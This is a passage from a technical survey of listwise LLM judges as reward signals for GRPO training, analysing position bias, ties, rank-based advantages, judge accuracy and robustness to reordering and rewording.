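Ties are more serious because the division enlarges even trivial differences in reward. If all eight responses get an adherence score of 4, their rewards differ only in repetition. Suppose seven responses share no word pairs with the speaker's last turn and the eighth has an overlap of 0.05. Their rewards are 4 and 3.8, and the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy receives the strongest possible penalty for a few repeated words, even though the judge found no difference in adherence. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for a reward that combines a judge's score with whether a plan worked when executed. When the judge gives every plan the same score, only the success rate ranks the plans.

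### A response's place in the list

A listwise judge may also favour certain slots in the list. In the simplest case, slot j adds a fixed amount b_j to the score of whichever response occupies it. The policy samples the eight responses independently, so if the code lists them in the order of sampling, a response's slot is unrelated to its content.

Under these conditions the slot bias has no average effect on training, provided the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The update for a response a is its reward times the gradient of its log-probability, and the expected contribution of the bias is

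$$\mathbb{E}\left[b_j \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a)\right] = b_j \nabla_w \sum_a \pi_w(a) = b_j \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

where w stands for the policy's weights and π_w(a) for the probability it gives to a. Probabilities always sum to 1, so rewarding responses regardless of their content pushes the policy in no particular direction. Over many groups, slot 1 rewards good and bad responses in proportion to how often the policy writes them, and the pushes average out.

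In any single group, however, the slot bias is noise. If slot 1 adds a point and the other scores tie, whichever response comes first gets +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the real signal. The scores in the first row of the table have a variance of 0.75. If slot biases add another 0.75, the lead of the response that scored 5 becomes about 1.22 instead of 1.73. The cancellation is no longer exact either, because the algorithm divides the bias by a standard deviation that each response affects.

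Shuffling the list wouldn't help, since independent sampling already makes the order random. Shuffling would help if the code had sorted the responses, say by length. Scoring the group several times in different orders and averaging the results would reduce the noise but require more LLM calls.

Some biases depend on both the slot and the content, and these remain even without the division. Suppose the judge takes a point off long responses in the last four slots but scores short responses fairly in every slot. A long response is in those slots half the time, so it loses half a point on average, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

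If the scorer prefers a certain kind of content, that preference affects a response's score wherever the response appears in the list. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model to propose improvements to software, using a second model, the verifier, to predict how useful each idea would be. Their analysis splits an idea's advantage into how far the idea scores above the average for its type and how far that type scores above the other types in the group. GRPO rewards both. In their experiments the policy increasingly proposed one type of idea, and a more accurate verifier made this worse. The leading type's share of proposals was 49.1% with the weakest of three verifiers and 62.5% with the strongest.

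Zou and colleagues counter this pressure by lowering the rewards of response types that usually score well. An adherence judge that gives an extra half point to any reply ending in a question would create the same pressure, and scoring the replies in a joint call would carry that half point into the advantages. But the correction lowers rewards whether the higher scores come from the judge's bias or from better replies. If replies that end in a question do follow strategies better, it would remove part of the signal that training needs.

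### Effects on the other scores

In a joint call, a response can also change the scores of its neighbours. A vivid reply might make seven plain ones look worse. The usual justification for subtracting the group mean assumes that this never happens. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO does when it happens. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, they show that the expected update credits a response with

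$$\text{its own expected reward} - \frac{1}{k-1} \times \text{the total expected reward of the others}$$

If the vivid reply lowers each of the other seven scores by 0.2, their mean falls by 0.2, and the reply gains as much as if its own score had been 0.2 higher. A reply that raises the other scores loses credit in the same way. The policy could therefore learn to write replies that stand out in a list, although the person in the conversation sees only one reply.

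If the judge's scores for a group of k responses always add up to the same total, GRPO enlarges the comparison effect by a factor of k/(k − 1), or about 14% for eight responses. A bonus that the judge gives equally to the whole group has no effect, even if the judge gave it because of one response's quality.

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on rewards that depend on the group by design, such as bonuses for giving different answers. In 12 training runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the final answer probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total. This strongly supports the mathematics but doesn't show how much listwise judges let one response affect another's score. The theory also assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the order of the other responses. A judge with position effects satisfies this assumption only on average over random orders.

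### Ranks instead of scores

If the sizes of the gaps between scores are unreliable, a training algorithm can ignore them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with one that depends only on rank. The best response in the group gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1) \cdot \frac{4}{k - 1}$$

For eight responses, the steps are about 0.57. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models are better at ordering responses than at measuring how far apart they are, because the models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

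The comparison of GOPO with GRPO used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled eight responses per prompt. On summarisation and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. GPT-5 then compared responses from the two sets of models. At the last checkpoints reported, GOPO's win rates ranged from 0.49 to 0.59 across models, tasks and sampling temperatures, and averaged about 0.54. This is a modest advantage in quality, and GOPO lost at some earlier checkpoints.

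The gain in speed may come partly from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that, with k responses, the random part of GOPO's update has an expected squared size 4(k + 1) / (3(k − 1)) times that of GRPO's, or 1.71 times for eight responses. They used one learning rate for both methods and link the larger updates to faster movement away from the starting model. A comparison with GRPO at a higher learning rate would help separate the benefit of ranking from that of larger updates.

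Choi and colleagues used rewards from learned reward models, whose finely graded scores rarely tie. They give no rule for handling ties, but a judge scoring eight responses on a 1–5 scale must produce some. The table compares two possible rules, one that gives tied responses their average rank and one that orders them arbitrarily.

| Scores | GRPO | Average ranks | Arbitrary order among ties |
|---|---|---|---|
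| 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | +1.73, +0.58, −0.58, −1.73 | +2.00, +0.86, −0.86, −2.00 | eight values from +2.00 to −2.00 |
| one 5, seven 4s | +2.65 and −0.38 | +2.00 and −0.29 | +2.00 for the 5, +1.43 to −2.00 for the 4s |
| eight 4s | 0 | 0 | +2.00 to −2.00 |

When tied responses share their average rank, GOPO behaves much like GRPO on these groups and gives slightly less weight to a lone stray score. Breaking ties arbitrarily is far worse, because it creates large differences between responses that the judge scored equally. Breaking them by place in the list would also add its own position effect.

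Averaging the ranks of tied responses doesn't help much once the scores have been multiplied by the repetition factor, because tied adherence scores then become slightly different rewards. A response that repeats one more pair of words can drop a full rank. Like any reward based on rank, GOPO also treats a 5 ahead of a 4 the same as a 5 ahead of a 2, even when the judge is right about the size of the gap.

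## Are joint scores more accurate than separate ones?

Joint scoring helps only if reading eight responses at once doesn't make the judge much worse at assessing each one. The most direct test is to give one judge the same items in different formats and compare its answers with known correct ones. Yu (2026) ran such a test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, using LunarLander, a simulation in which a program learns to land a small craft between two flags.

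### One judge, three formats

Yu took landing programs from five stages of training and wrote text descriptions of their flights from a given moment to the end, including positions, engine use and outcome. The 2,046 descriptions formed 279 groups of about seven, with 6,792 pairs within groups. The judges were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each judge scored every description on its own from 0 to 10, ranked each group in one call, and compared three pairs from each group directly. When ranking, the judges could put descriptions of about equal quality in the same tier. The simulator's reward determined the true order.

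The percentages below are the share of pairs the judge ordered correctly, with a tie counting as half right. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Judge | Scored singly | Ranked as a group | Compared in pairs | Ties in single scores | Ranking minus scoring | Comparing minus scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% | +7.2 points (5.5 to 9.0) | +8.2 points (5.3 to 11.2) |
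| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% | +10.5 points (8.5 to 12.5) | +9.9 points (6.2 to 13.6) |

Ranking a whole group in one call was about as accurate as comparing pairs directly. The direct comparisons cover only 823 of the pairs, so that column isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

Yu attributes the weakness of single scores to bunching, where many descriptions get the same score. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, which together made up almost half of the descriptions, and half of all pairs tied. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs, even though the prompt explicitly allowed ties. Bunching also explains why the stronger judge was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring, which Yu had not predicted.

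Ties probably do not explain the whole gap, however. A tie counts as half right, so breaking ties at random would not raise a judge's accuracy on average, and the rankings must therefore contain information that the scores lack. Half of Flash's pairs were tied, and these contributed 25 points to its 55.3% accuracy. The other half contributed about 30 points, so Flash ordered only about 61% of the untied pairs correctly, compared with 66% of all pairs when it ranked. The untied pairs may have been harder or easier than the rest, but a finer scale alone might not have closed the gap.

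The advantage of ranking also depended on how much the flights differed in quality. When the difference was clear, ranking and comparing were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. For flights of nearly equal quality, every format was close to chance.

The low overall accuracy is partly due to how the simulator scores landings. When one lander crashed and the other didn't, the judges' rankings were essentially always right. When one came to rest and the other ran out of time, their rankings matched the simulator's only 62–66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention this rule, so some sensible preferences counted as errors.

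Yu tested listwise ranking with ties allowed, which is close to listwise scoring. A judge with five score levels can't keep ties as low as 2.7%, because even if it spreads eight responses as evenly as possible, 3 of the 28 pairs tie, or about 11%. It also has to write numbers again, and it might go back to giving mostly 0s and 9s. Seeing the whole group might counteract that, but the experiment didn't test this.

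### The accuracy that GRPO needs

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference grades across a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how this can mislead anyone who uses the scores to choose between responses to the same prompt. The argument starts by splitting the score of response i to prompt x into two parts:

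$$s_{x,i} = m_x + d_{x,i}$$

Here m_x is the average score of the responses to that prompt, and d_{x,i} is the response's distance from that average. In GRPO, m_x cancels just as a shared call error does, so the advantages depend only on the distances.

A judge's scores may capture m_x very well, meaning that they reflect which prompts tend to get good responses, but GRPO uses none of that information. For example, a judge that gave a 5 to every response where the strategy was easy to carry out, and a 2 to every response where it was hard, could agree well with human graders overall, but every advantage computed from its scores would be zero.

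Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real questions to chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Reference grades that came with the data served as the ground truth. About 81% of the variance in those grades was between prompts. A judge that gave all four responses their prompt's exact average grade would therefore have an overall correlation of √0.81 = 0.9 with the reference grades but be useless for GRPO.

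GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference grades at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. The response it scored highest was the best of the four in 31.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice, a measure Landesberg reports as "recovery".

A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is weak for GRPO. If the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, then by Zheng and colleagues' formula, a response one standard deviation better than its group would get an advantage with the correct sign about 62% of the time in groups of eight. At a correlation of 0.70, it would be about 85%. These figures are rough because errors from ties don't follow a normal distribution.

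GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 66.5% of the pairs within a prompt tied. The top score was tied for 99% of prompts, compared with the 40–47% that Gondara and colleagues found on a scale of the same length, so tie rates evidently depend on the judge and the responses as well as on the scale. With ties counted as half right, GPT-5's accuracy was 55.2%, almost the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's on the landers. Among the pairs it scored differently, GPT-5 ordered 67.6% correctly.

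A better judge helps a great deal. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same family as the judge Wang and colleagues used, had 0.42 and recovered 47.7%. All five judges in this comparison had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

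Test results also depend on how similar the responses are. When Landesberg included pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it had become no better at distinguishing similar responses. A candidate group in GRPO contains similar responses, because one policy writes them all. In a small pilot with this arrangement, one Llama model wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference grades. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%, hardly better than choosing at random. The exact figures are unreliable with only 24 prompts, but this test resembles training more closely than Landesberg's others.

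### Does comparison recover the lost differences?

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs under single scoring to 3.9%, and accuracy, counting ties as half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the single scores had tied although the reference grades differed. With the pairwise prompt, GPT-5 chose between the responses in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently detect many differences that didn't show up in its single scores, which supports Yu's explanation on a very different task.

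The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair in a set of four responses and the developer chose the overall winner. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from single scores and 12.3% from pairwise comparison. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% from single scores and 68.6% from pairwise comparison, which also used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's single scores recovered only 21.0% on the main benchmark, so the test conditions clearly mattered more than the format. Landesberg never showed a judge all four responses in one call, so the results cover joint reading only for pairs.

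*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* includes a condition in which the judge reads the whole group of responses. It tested 13 language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer as judges on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each prompt had four responses, and the judge had to identify the preferred one. The table gives average accuracy across the 13 judges.

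| Task | Scored singly | Ranked as a group | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Precise instruction following | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| Average | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% |

Ranking is more accurate on average, but random choice would be right 25% of the time. Weak judgment alone should give accuracy near that level, so something else probably lowers these figures, such as ties or unusable answers that the scoring rule counts as wrong. If so, the table partly measures which format small models can complete.

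The average also hides large differences between models. Ranking was better than single scoring for seven of the 13 judges, worse for five and equal for one. Mistral 7B rose from 7.9% with single scores to 30.6% with ranking, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 32.2% to 15.3%, so a developer who chose a format based on the average would make the Qwen3 judge much worse.

In the same paper's second test, judges chose the best of up to 16 responses from one model to general chat, mathematics and instruction-following prompts. This time the order reversed, and single scoring did better than both ranking and pairwise comparison. Choices from the two comparative formats sometimes got worse as the number of responses grew. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* suggests that this setting is harder because responses from one model are so similar. This is a concern for GRPO, because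 its candidate groups also consist of similar responses from one model. It is uncertain how far the result applies to large judges, since the five tested had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and may have been unable to keep track of 16 responses at once.

### Actual joint scores

In all the joint formats so far, the judge put the responses in order. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, used a prompt much closer to the one in Wang and colleagues' system. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reads all the responses to a prompt, writes its own criteria, evaluates each response in words and then gives each a score from 0.0 to 10.0.

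Lee and colleagues compared this judge, with and without further training, with a pointwise reward model built from the same base model. The pointwise model reads one response and outputs only a number. They tested the models on held-out examples from the training datasets, in groups of two to eight responses, and on two public benchmarks of preference pairs, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. Kendall's τ measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

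| Test | Pointwise model, trained | Listwise scores, no training | Listwise scores, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples (Kendall's τ) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| RM-Bench, average accuracy | 75.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| PPE, competition mathematics | 76.1% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| PPE, programming | 59.5% | 56.9% | 50.0% |
| PPE, instruction following | 64.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| PPE, average accuracy | 65.8% | 67.2% | 64.0% |

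Joint scoring was far better at mathematics and far worse at instruction following, where its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But the two kinds of model differ in more than how many responses they read at once. The listwise judge reasons in writing before it scores, which helps in mathematics whether it reads one solution or several. The pointwise model was trained on about 43,000 prompts, while the untrained judge learned from none of them. Each result also comes from a single training run.

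Tied scores are unlikely to be the main reason why the models that read responses jointly did badly on instruction following. LatentRM, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, passes the judge's written evaluations to a second network, which outputs a real number for each response, and such numbers rarely tie. LatentRM had the highest average accuracy on PPE, 72.1%, but its accuracy on instruction following was only 55.4%.

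LatentRM also shows that written scores can lose information after the judge has read the whole group. Its numbers reached a τ of 0.71 on the held-out examples, compared with 0.59 for the trained judge's written scores. Part of that gain may come from differences in training. However, Lee and colleagues also tracked a number-producing network that received the same text as a judge writing its scores, and the network again ordered the responses much better. A listwise judge could therefore describe a difference between two replies to Sophia in its reasons and still give both a 4.

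*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* offers a different kind of evidence for joint scoring. It trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to find the first mistake in a worked solution. The reward was the plausibility that the same base model assigned to a batch of such verdicts when it read them together. The paper compared the trained model with the base model judging one solution at a time without this training. It tested both on ProcessBench, a benchmark with four sets of mathematics problems and annotations marking the first error in each faulty solution. The trained model's F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, was higher on all four sets, at 58.3 versus 49.8 on the easiest and 39.8 versus 26.6 on the hardest.

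The paper attributes these gains to joint scoring, but its comparison can't establish that, because the baseline was untrained and the trained model is tested on one solution at a time. Training a model in the same way on separate verdicts would show how much joint scoring adds. Each batch also held about 13 solutions drawn at random from the training set, so the judge was not comparing different answers to the same problem.

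As mentioned earlier, in-context learning can cause a batch to receive a high score simply because every solution in it has the same verdict, either "wrong from the first step" or "no mistakes", whatever the solutions contain. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* adds a penalty when these two verdicts make up too much of a batch. A listwise adherence judge might similarly tend to repeat its first score down the list.

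### From landers and mathematics to strategies

None of these experiments asked a judge whether a reply carried out a written strategy. The nearest task is instruction following, where the evidence conflicts. Small judges did better when they ranked a group than when they scored responses singly (18.0% against 12.2%), though both results were below chance. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the pointwise model was about ten points more accurate than the listwise judges, but it also differed from them in design and training. IF-RewardBench (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, may be a closer match. Landesberg cites its argument that testing judges on whole lists reflects their use in training better than testing them only on pairs.

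Joint scoring may help more with one part of Wang and colleagues' adherence score than with the other. To check coverage, the judge compares each reply with the strategy. It can see whether a reply to Sophia mentions a shared memory, and reading seven other replies adds little. For the likely effect, the judge has no such fixed standard. Deciding which of two apologies is warmer is easier than deciding whether one deserves a 3 or a 4 for its power to rebuild trust. If comparison helps adherence judges, it probably helps mostly with the likely effect. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it by grading the two parts separately.

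A more serious obstacle is that the candidates are similar, since all eight replies come from one policy with one strategy in its prompt. Once the policy has learned to include most of what a strategy requires, many groups will contain only small differences in adherence, and Yu found every format close to chance on small differences. Writing reasons before the scores, as Wang and colleagues' judge does, may not help. In one of Landesberg's tests, with 300 prompts and single scores, prompting the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%.

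A judge can also pass a sensible accuracy test and still fail on the responses that a policy produces. For a later experiment, Yu added a requirement that the lander finish on the left half of the pad. Before any training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But almost all the early comparisons in training were between two crashes, because a beginner policy can't yet land on either side, and the descriptions left out the speeds and leg contacts needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact. After Yu added these details, the judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53% on similar ones.

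For strategy adherence, this means testing the judge on replies from the policy at several stages of training, including early groups in which every reply misses the point. To test the format directly, a researcher could have the same judge score the same groups of eight once in a joint call and once in eight separate calls, with the same 1–5 scale and instructions. People could supply the reference grades. For coverage, the researcher could also create replies whose correct order is known, by taking one that carries out the whole strategy and removing the shared memory from one copy, the memory and the plan from another, and so on.

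## Do scores survive changes of order, wording and company?

The accuracy tests so far scored each set of responses once. A perturbation test scores the same responses again after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the list, the wording of the prompt or the other responses in the list. If the scores change, GRPO trains on the change as if it were a difference in quality.

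*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a judge's ranking of responses survives rewording of the request. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses with the same content in different styles, for example a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, a language model wrote a request that suits it best of the four, then paraphrased the request twice. A judge counts as consistent on a request if it ranks the four responses the same way under all three phrasings.

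| Judge | Format | Pairs ordered correctly | Suitable response put first | Same order all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | listwise ranking | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | pointwise scoring | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Qwen3-235B | listwise ranking | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3-235B | pointwise scoring | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model, one response at a time | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |

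When the same model was the judge, ranking the responses as a group was more accurate than scoring each one alone, but much less consistent. The consistency test is stricter for rankings than for scores, so the lower consistency is weaker evidence against joint judging than it seems.

### One order out of 24

Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways. A judge that picked an order at random each time would return the same one three times in only 1 of 576 cases, so a consistency rate of 10% is far above chance. Suppose that, for each request, a judge returns one particular order with probability p. It will be consistent in roughly p³ of cases, so a rate of 10.08% corresponds to a p of about 0.47, and 42.26% to about 0.75. The test counts a swap of third and fourth place as inconsistent, just as it does a complete reversal.

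Part of the order is also arbitrary, because each request has one suitable response and nothing determines how the other three should rank. A judge that always put the suitable response first and ordered the rest at random would be perfectly accurate by Zhou and Li's measures but consistent in about 3% of cases.

A pointwise judge can pass the test by giving tied scores. If it gives all four responses an 8 under every phrasing, their order never changes. Zhou and Li count ties as errors when they measure accuracy, so ties raise a pointwise judge's consistency but lower its accuracy, and the drop can be large. Llama-3.1-8B ordered only 30.00% of pairs correctly with pointwise scores, below the 50% expected from guessing without ties.

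Ties can't explain the result for the Skywork reward model, which rarely ties because it outputs a real number for each response. It still reproduced the full order in 58% of cases. Having to produce a complete order therefore doesn't fully explain the listwise judges' instability. Some of it may come from the list itself, because Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before showing them to a listwise judge. If they shuffled again for each phrasing, the 10.08% combines the effects of new wording and a new order.

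An adherence judge that scores eight responses from 1 to 5 can give three equally unsuitable replies the same 2, whereas a ranking judge has to invent an order for them. But a reply on the border between 3 and 4 can still change score when the prompt changes, and the effect on its advantage depends on the other scores in the group. If the scores are 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 and one of the 4s becomes a 3, that reply's advantage falls from +0.58 to −0.44, while the other seven move by less than 0.2. In a group of eight 4s, the same change would give the reply the largest possible penalty.

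A training reward should therefore be tested on the average change in each response's advantage rather than on whether its scores stay identical, because the change in advantage distinguishes harmless score changes from those that reverse the direction of training.

### Order in the list

Most measurements of position effects use pairs of responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, presented each pair in both orders. Averaged over judges, the same response was picked both times in 62 to 66% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. When judging relevance, the judges picked whichever response came first in 17.9% of comparisons and whichever came second in 2.9%.

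Combining many comparisons doesn't remove a judge's preference for one position unless each response appears equally often in both positions. In Gondara and colleagues' all-pairs tournament, the first response in the list was always Response A and the last was always Response B. With DeepSeek as the judge, the last of four responses won for 44.6% of prompts. With Nemotron, the first won for 67.5%. Without a position effect, both figures would be near 25%, because the order of the list had almost no relation to quality.

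In joint scoring, an item's score can also depend on the order of the other items, even when the item itself stays in place. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 25 unrelated items per prompt. The tasks included deciding whether social media comments were harmful and grading students' short answers. When an item kept its slot and the others moved, about 11% of decisions changed. In the first slot, where the model had not yet written any other verdict, only 4.0% changed.

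The effect that Xie and Alanwar measured is more complicated than the slot bias described in the discussion of GRPO, where each slot adds a fixed amount to a score. A developer could remove a fixed bias exactly by rotating eight responses through the eight slots in eight calls and averaging the scores. This would leave much of the measured effect, because rotation keeps nearly the same neighbours in the same sequence. Random orders vary both the slot and the sequence.

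Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested averaging over different orders of the responses, using a prompt close to the adherence judge's. Their judge read four responses in one call, scored each from 0 to 100 for factual reliability and gave a short rationale. They ran the prompt on seven orders and combined the results, with half the weight on the average score and most of the rest on ranks and how often each response came first. The task was to pick the best response in 300 cases from RewardBench 2.

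| Judge | One order | Seven orders | Wrong became right | Right became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 91.33% | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 89.67% | 17 | 7 |

The gain for GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025), while the gain for Claude is less certain (p = 0.064). Both seven-order figures are averages over three complete runs, so each compares 21 calls with one. Extra calls alone don't seem to explain the improvement, because repeating the original order gave no stable gain. In a separate single run, GPT-5.4 got most of the benefit from three orders.

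But averaging removed only half of GPT-5.4's 42 original mistakes and introduced five new ones, leaving its accuracy at 91%. If a judge were right 86% of the time in each order and its errors were independent, a majority vote over seven orders would be right about 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that errors from the same model on the same responses are likely to be correlated.

The method for combining orders matters too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge compare pairs of responses in both orders. Choosing a verdict in each order and then merging the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Merging the judge's probabilities before choosing the most likely verdict gave 73.1%, probably because it keeps information about how confident each verdict was. This favours averaging listwise scores across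 orders over voting on a winner.

### Repeated scores as a reward

DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judge models, supports this kind of averaging. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call its scoring "pointwise" because each response gets its own score, but one call can read several responses, so it is listwise as defined here. The model writes criteria for the question, criticises the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. A developer can sample the judgment repeatedly, shuffling the responses beforehand, and add up each response's scores. Liu and colleagues used up to 32 samples and trained a second model to recognise poor judgments so that they can be left out of the total.

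Summing scores across calls makes the scale finer. One call on a 1–5 scale has five possible scores, while the sum of four calls has 17 possible values, from 4 to 20. Liu and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is when the responses differ in ways that individual scores are too coarse to show.

In GRPO, however, having fewer ties can do harm. If eight responses carry out the strategy equally well, a single call might score them all 4, but the totals of several calls will rarely tie, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the leftover noise. Averaging over m independent orders divides the variance of order-related error by m, but this helps only if the responses really differ, because otherwise the division scales the remaining error back up. A developer could round the averages to whole scores or leave out the division.

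Scoring adherence in seven orders would modestly increase the number of judge calls in the system that Wang and colleagues built. A starting point already takes 27 calls, one of which scores adherence, so the total would rise to 33, an increase of 22%. However, listwise scoring would then need almost as many calls to score adherence as pointwise scoring, seven compared with eight, and each listwise call has to process all eight responses.

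### Training a judge to ignore order

A developer who controls the judge can try to remove the position effect in advance, so that each group again needs only one call. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, train a judge with a variant of GRPO called EIS-GRPO (Equivalent Initial State GRPO). The training data are pairs in which one response is known to be correct. For each pair, the judge produces 16 verdicts with the responses in one order and 16 with them reversed. A verdict's advantage is the sum of two comparisons:

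$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(\text{all } 32)}{\text{std}(\text{all } 32)} + \frac{R - \text{mean}(\text{same } 16)}{\text{std}(\text{same } 16)}$$

Here R is the verdict's reward, mainly 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that always picks the first response is right 16 times in one order and wrong 16 times in the other. Ordinary GRPO would treat the two orders as separate groups, and since the rewards within each group are identical, they would provide no training signal. Comparing all 32 verdicts gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the judge less likely to pick the first response in the order where that is wrong.

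After the training, a 7-billion-parameter judge picked the same winner in both orders for 81.14% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 68.86%, and for 80.51% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, up from 68.58%. Ordinary GRPO with both orders as separate examples reached 77.71% and 77.95% and took twice as long to train. The judge was right in both orders for 56.86% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 49.14%, so part of the gain in consistency came from correct verdicts.

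There are two obstacles to using this method for strategy adherence. First, Xu and colleagues trained the judge on logic and mathematics problems with known answers, and it became worse at some conversational tasks. Its accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 83.26% to 77.83%. Training on dialogue might avoid that, but it would need pairs of replies whose correct order is known. Second, the method covers only pairs so far. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so training could include only a small sample of them, and nobody has shown that robustness to the sampled orders would extend to the rest.

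Xu and colleagues also found that judges tend to be less consistent on benchmarks where they are less accurate. A policy's eight replies to one strategy are hard to tell apart, so position may affect their scores more than it does in tests where the responses clearly differ.

### Wording

RMGAP changes the request that the responses answer, while other studies change the scoring instructions. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges scoring summaries are highly sensitive to the range of scores allowed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed details of the scoring prompt, such as replacing the usual numerals with Roman ones. Every tested judge's scores shifted, though those of stronger judges tended to shift less. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the score descriptions can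 also matter, since a judge may favor the option in a particular position on the list.

These two kinds of wording affect training differently. The scoring instructions stay the same throughout a training run. A poorly chosen range may bunch the scores or favour one level, but it does so in every group, so it adds a consistent bias rather than random noise. The conflicting ranges in Wang and colleagues' prompt are therefore more worrying than if judges were insensitive to the range, because the judge has to choose one of them in every call.

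The strategy, by contrast, is worded differently at every turn. "Acknowledge her feelings and suggest a plan" and "suggest a plan once you have acknowledged how she feels" describe the same reply to Sophia. If the second version raises all eight scores by a point, GRPO subtracts the change. If it changes the ranking of the replies, as paraphrases often did in RMGAP, the policy learns to prefer different replies for the same instruction. In the earlier test, trivial edits moved goal scores by as much as the scores often differed between responses, so it is hard to assume that adherence scores are stable.

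*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* proposes rotating the score options so that each appears equally often in every position. Its design puts each score in each position twice, which takes ten calls for a five-level scale. Combining each of the ten rotations with each of seven response orders would take 70 calls. A developer could instead make seven calls, each with a different response order, rotation and paraphrase of the strategy. Averaging the scores would then reduce all three kinds of error, though the developer couldn't tell from the average which kind was largest.

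### The other responses

Other responses can influence a score in at least two ways. Contrast means that a response scores lower beside strong responses and higher beside weak ones. For example, the waterfall reply to Sophia could score 5 in a group of tactless replies and 4 in a group of good ones. Anchoring means that an example or score already in the prompt pulls later scores towards it. The judge's own output could also cause anchoring, if giving the first reply a 3 makes a 3 more likely for the next.

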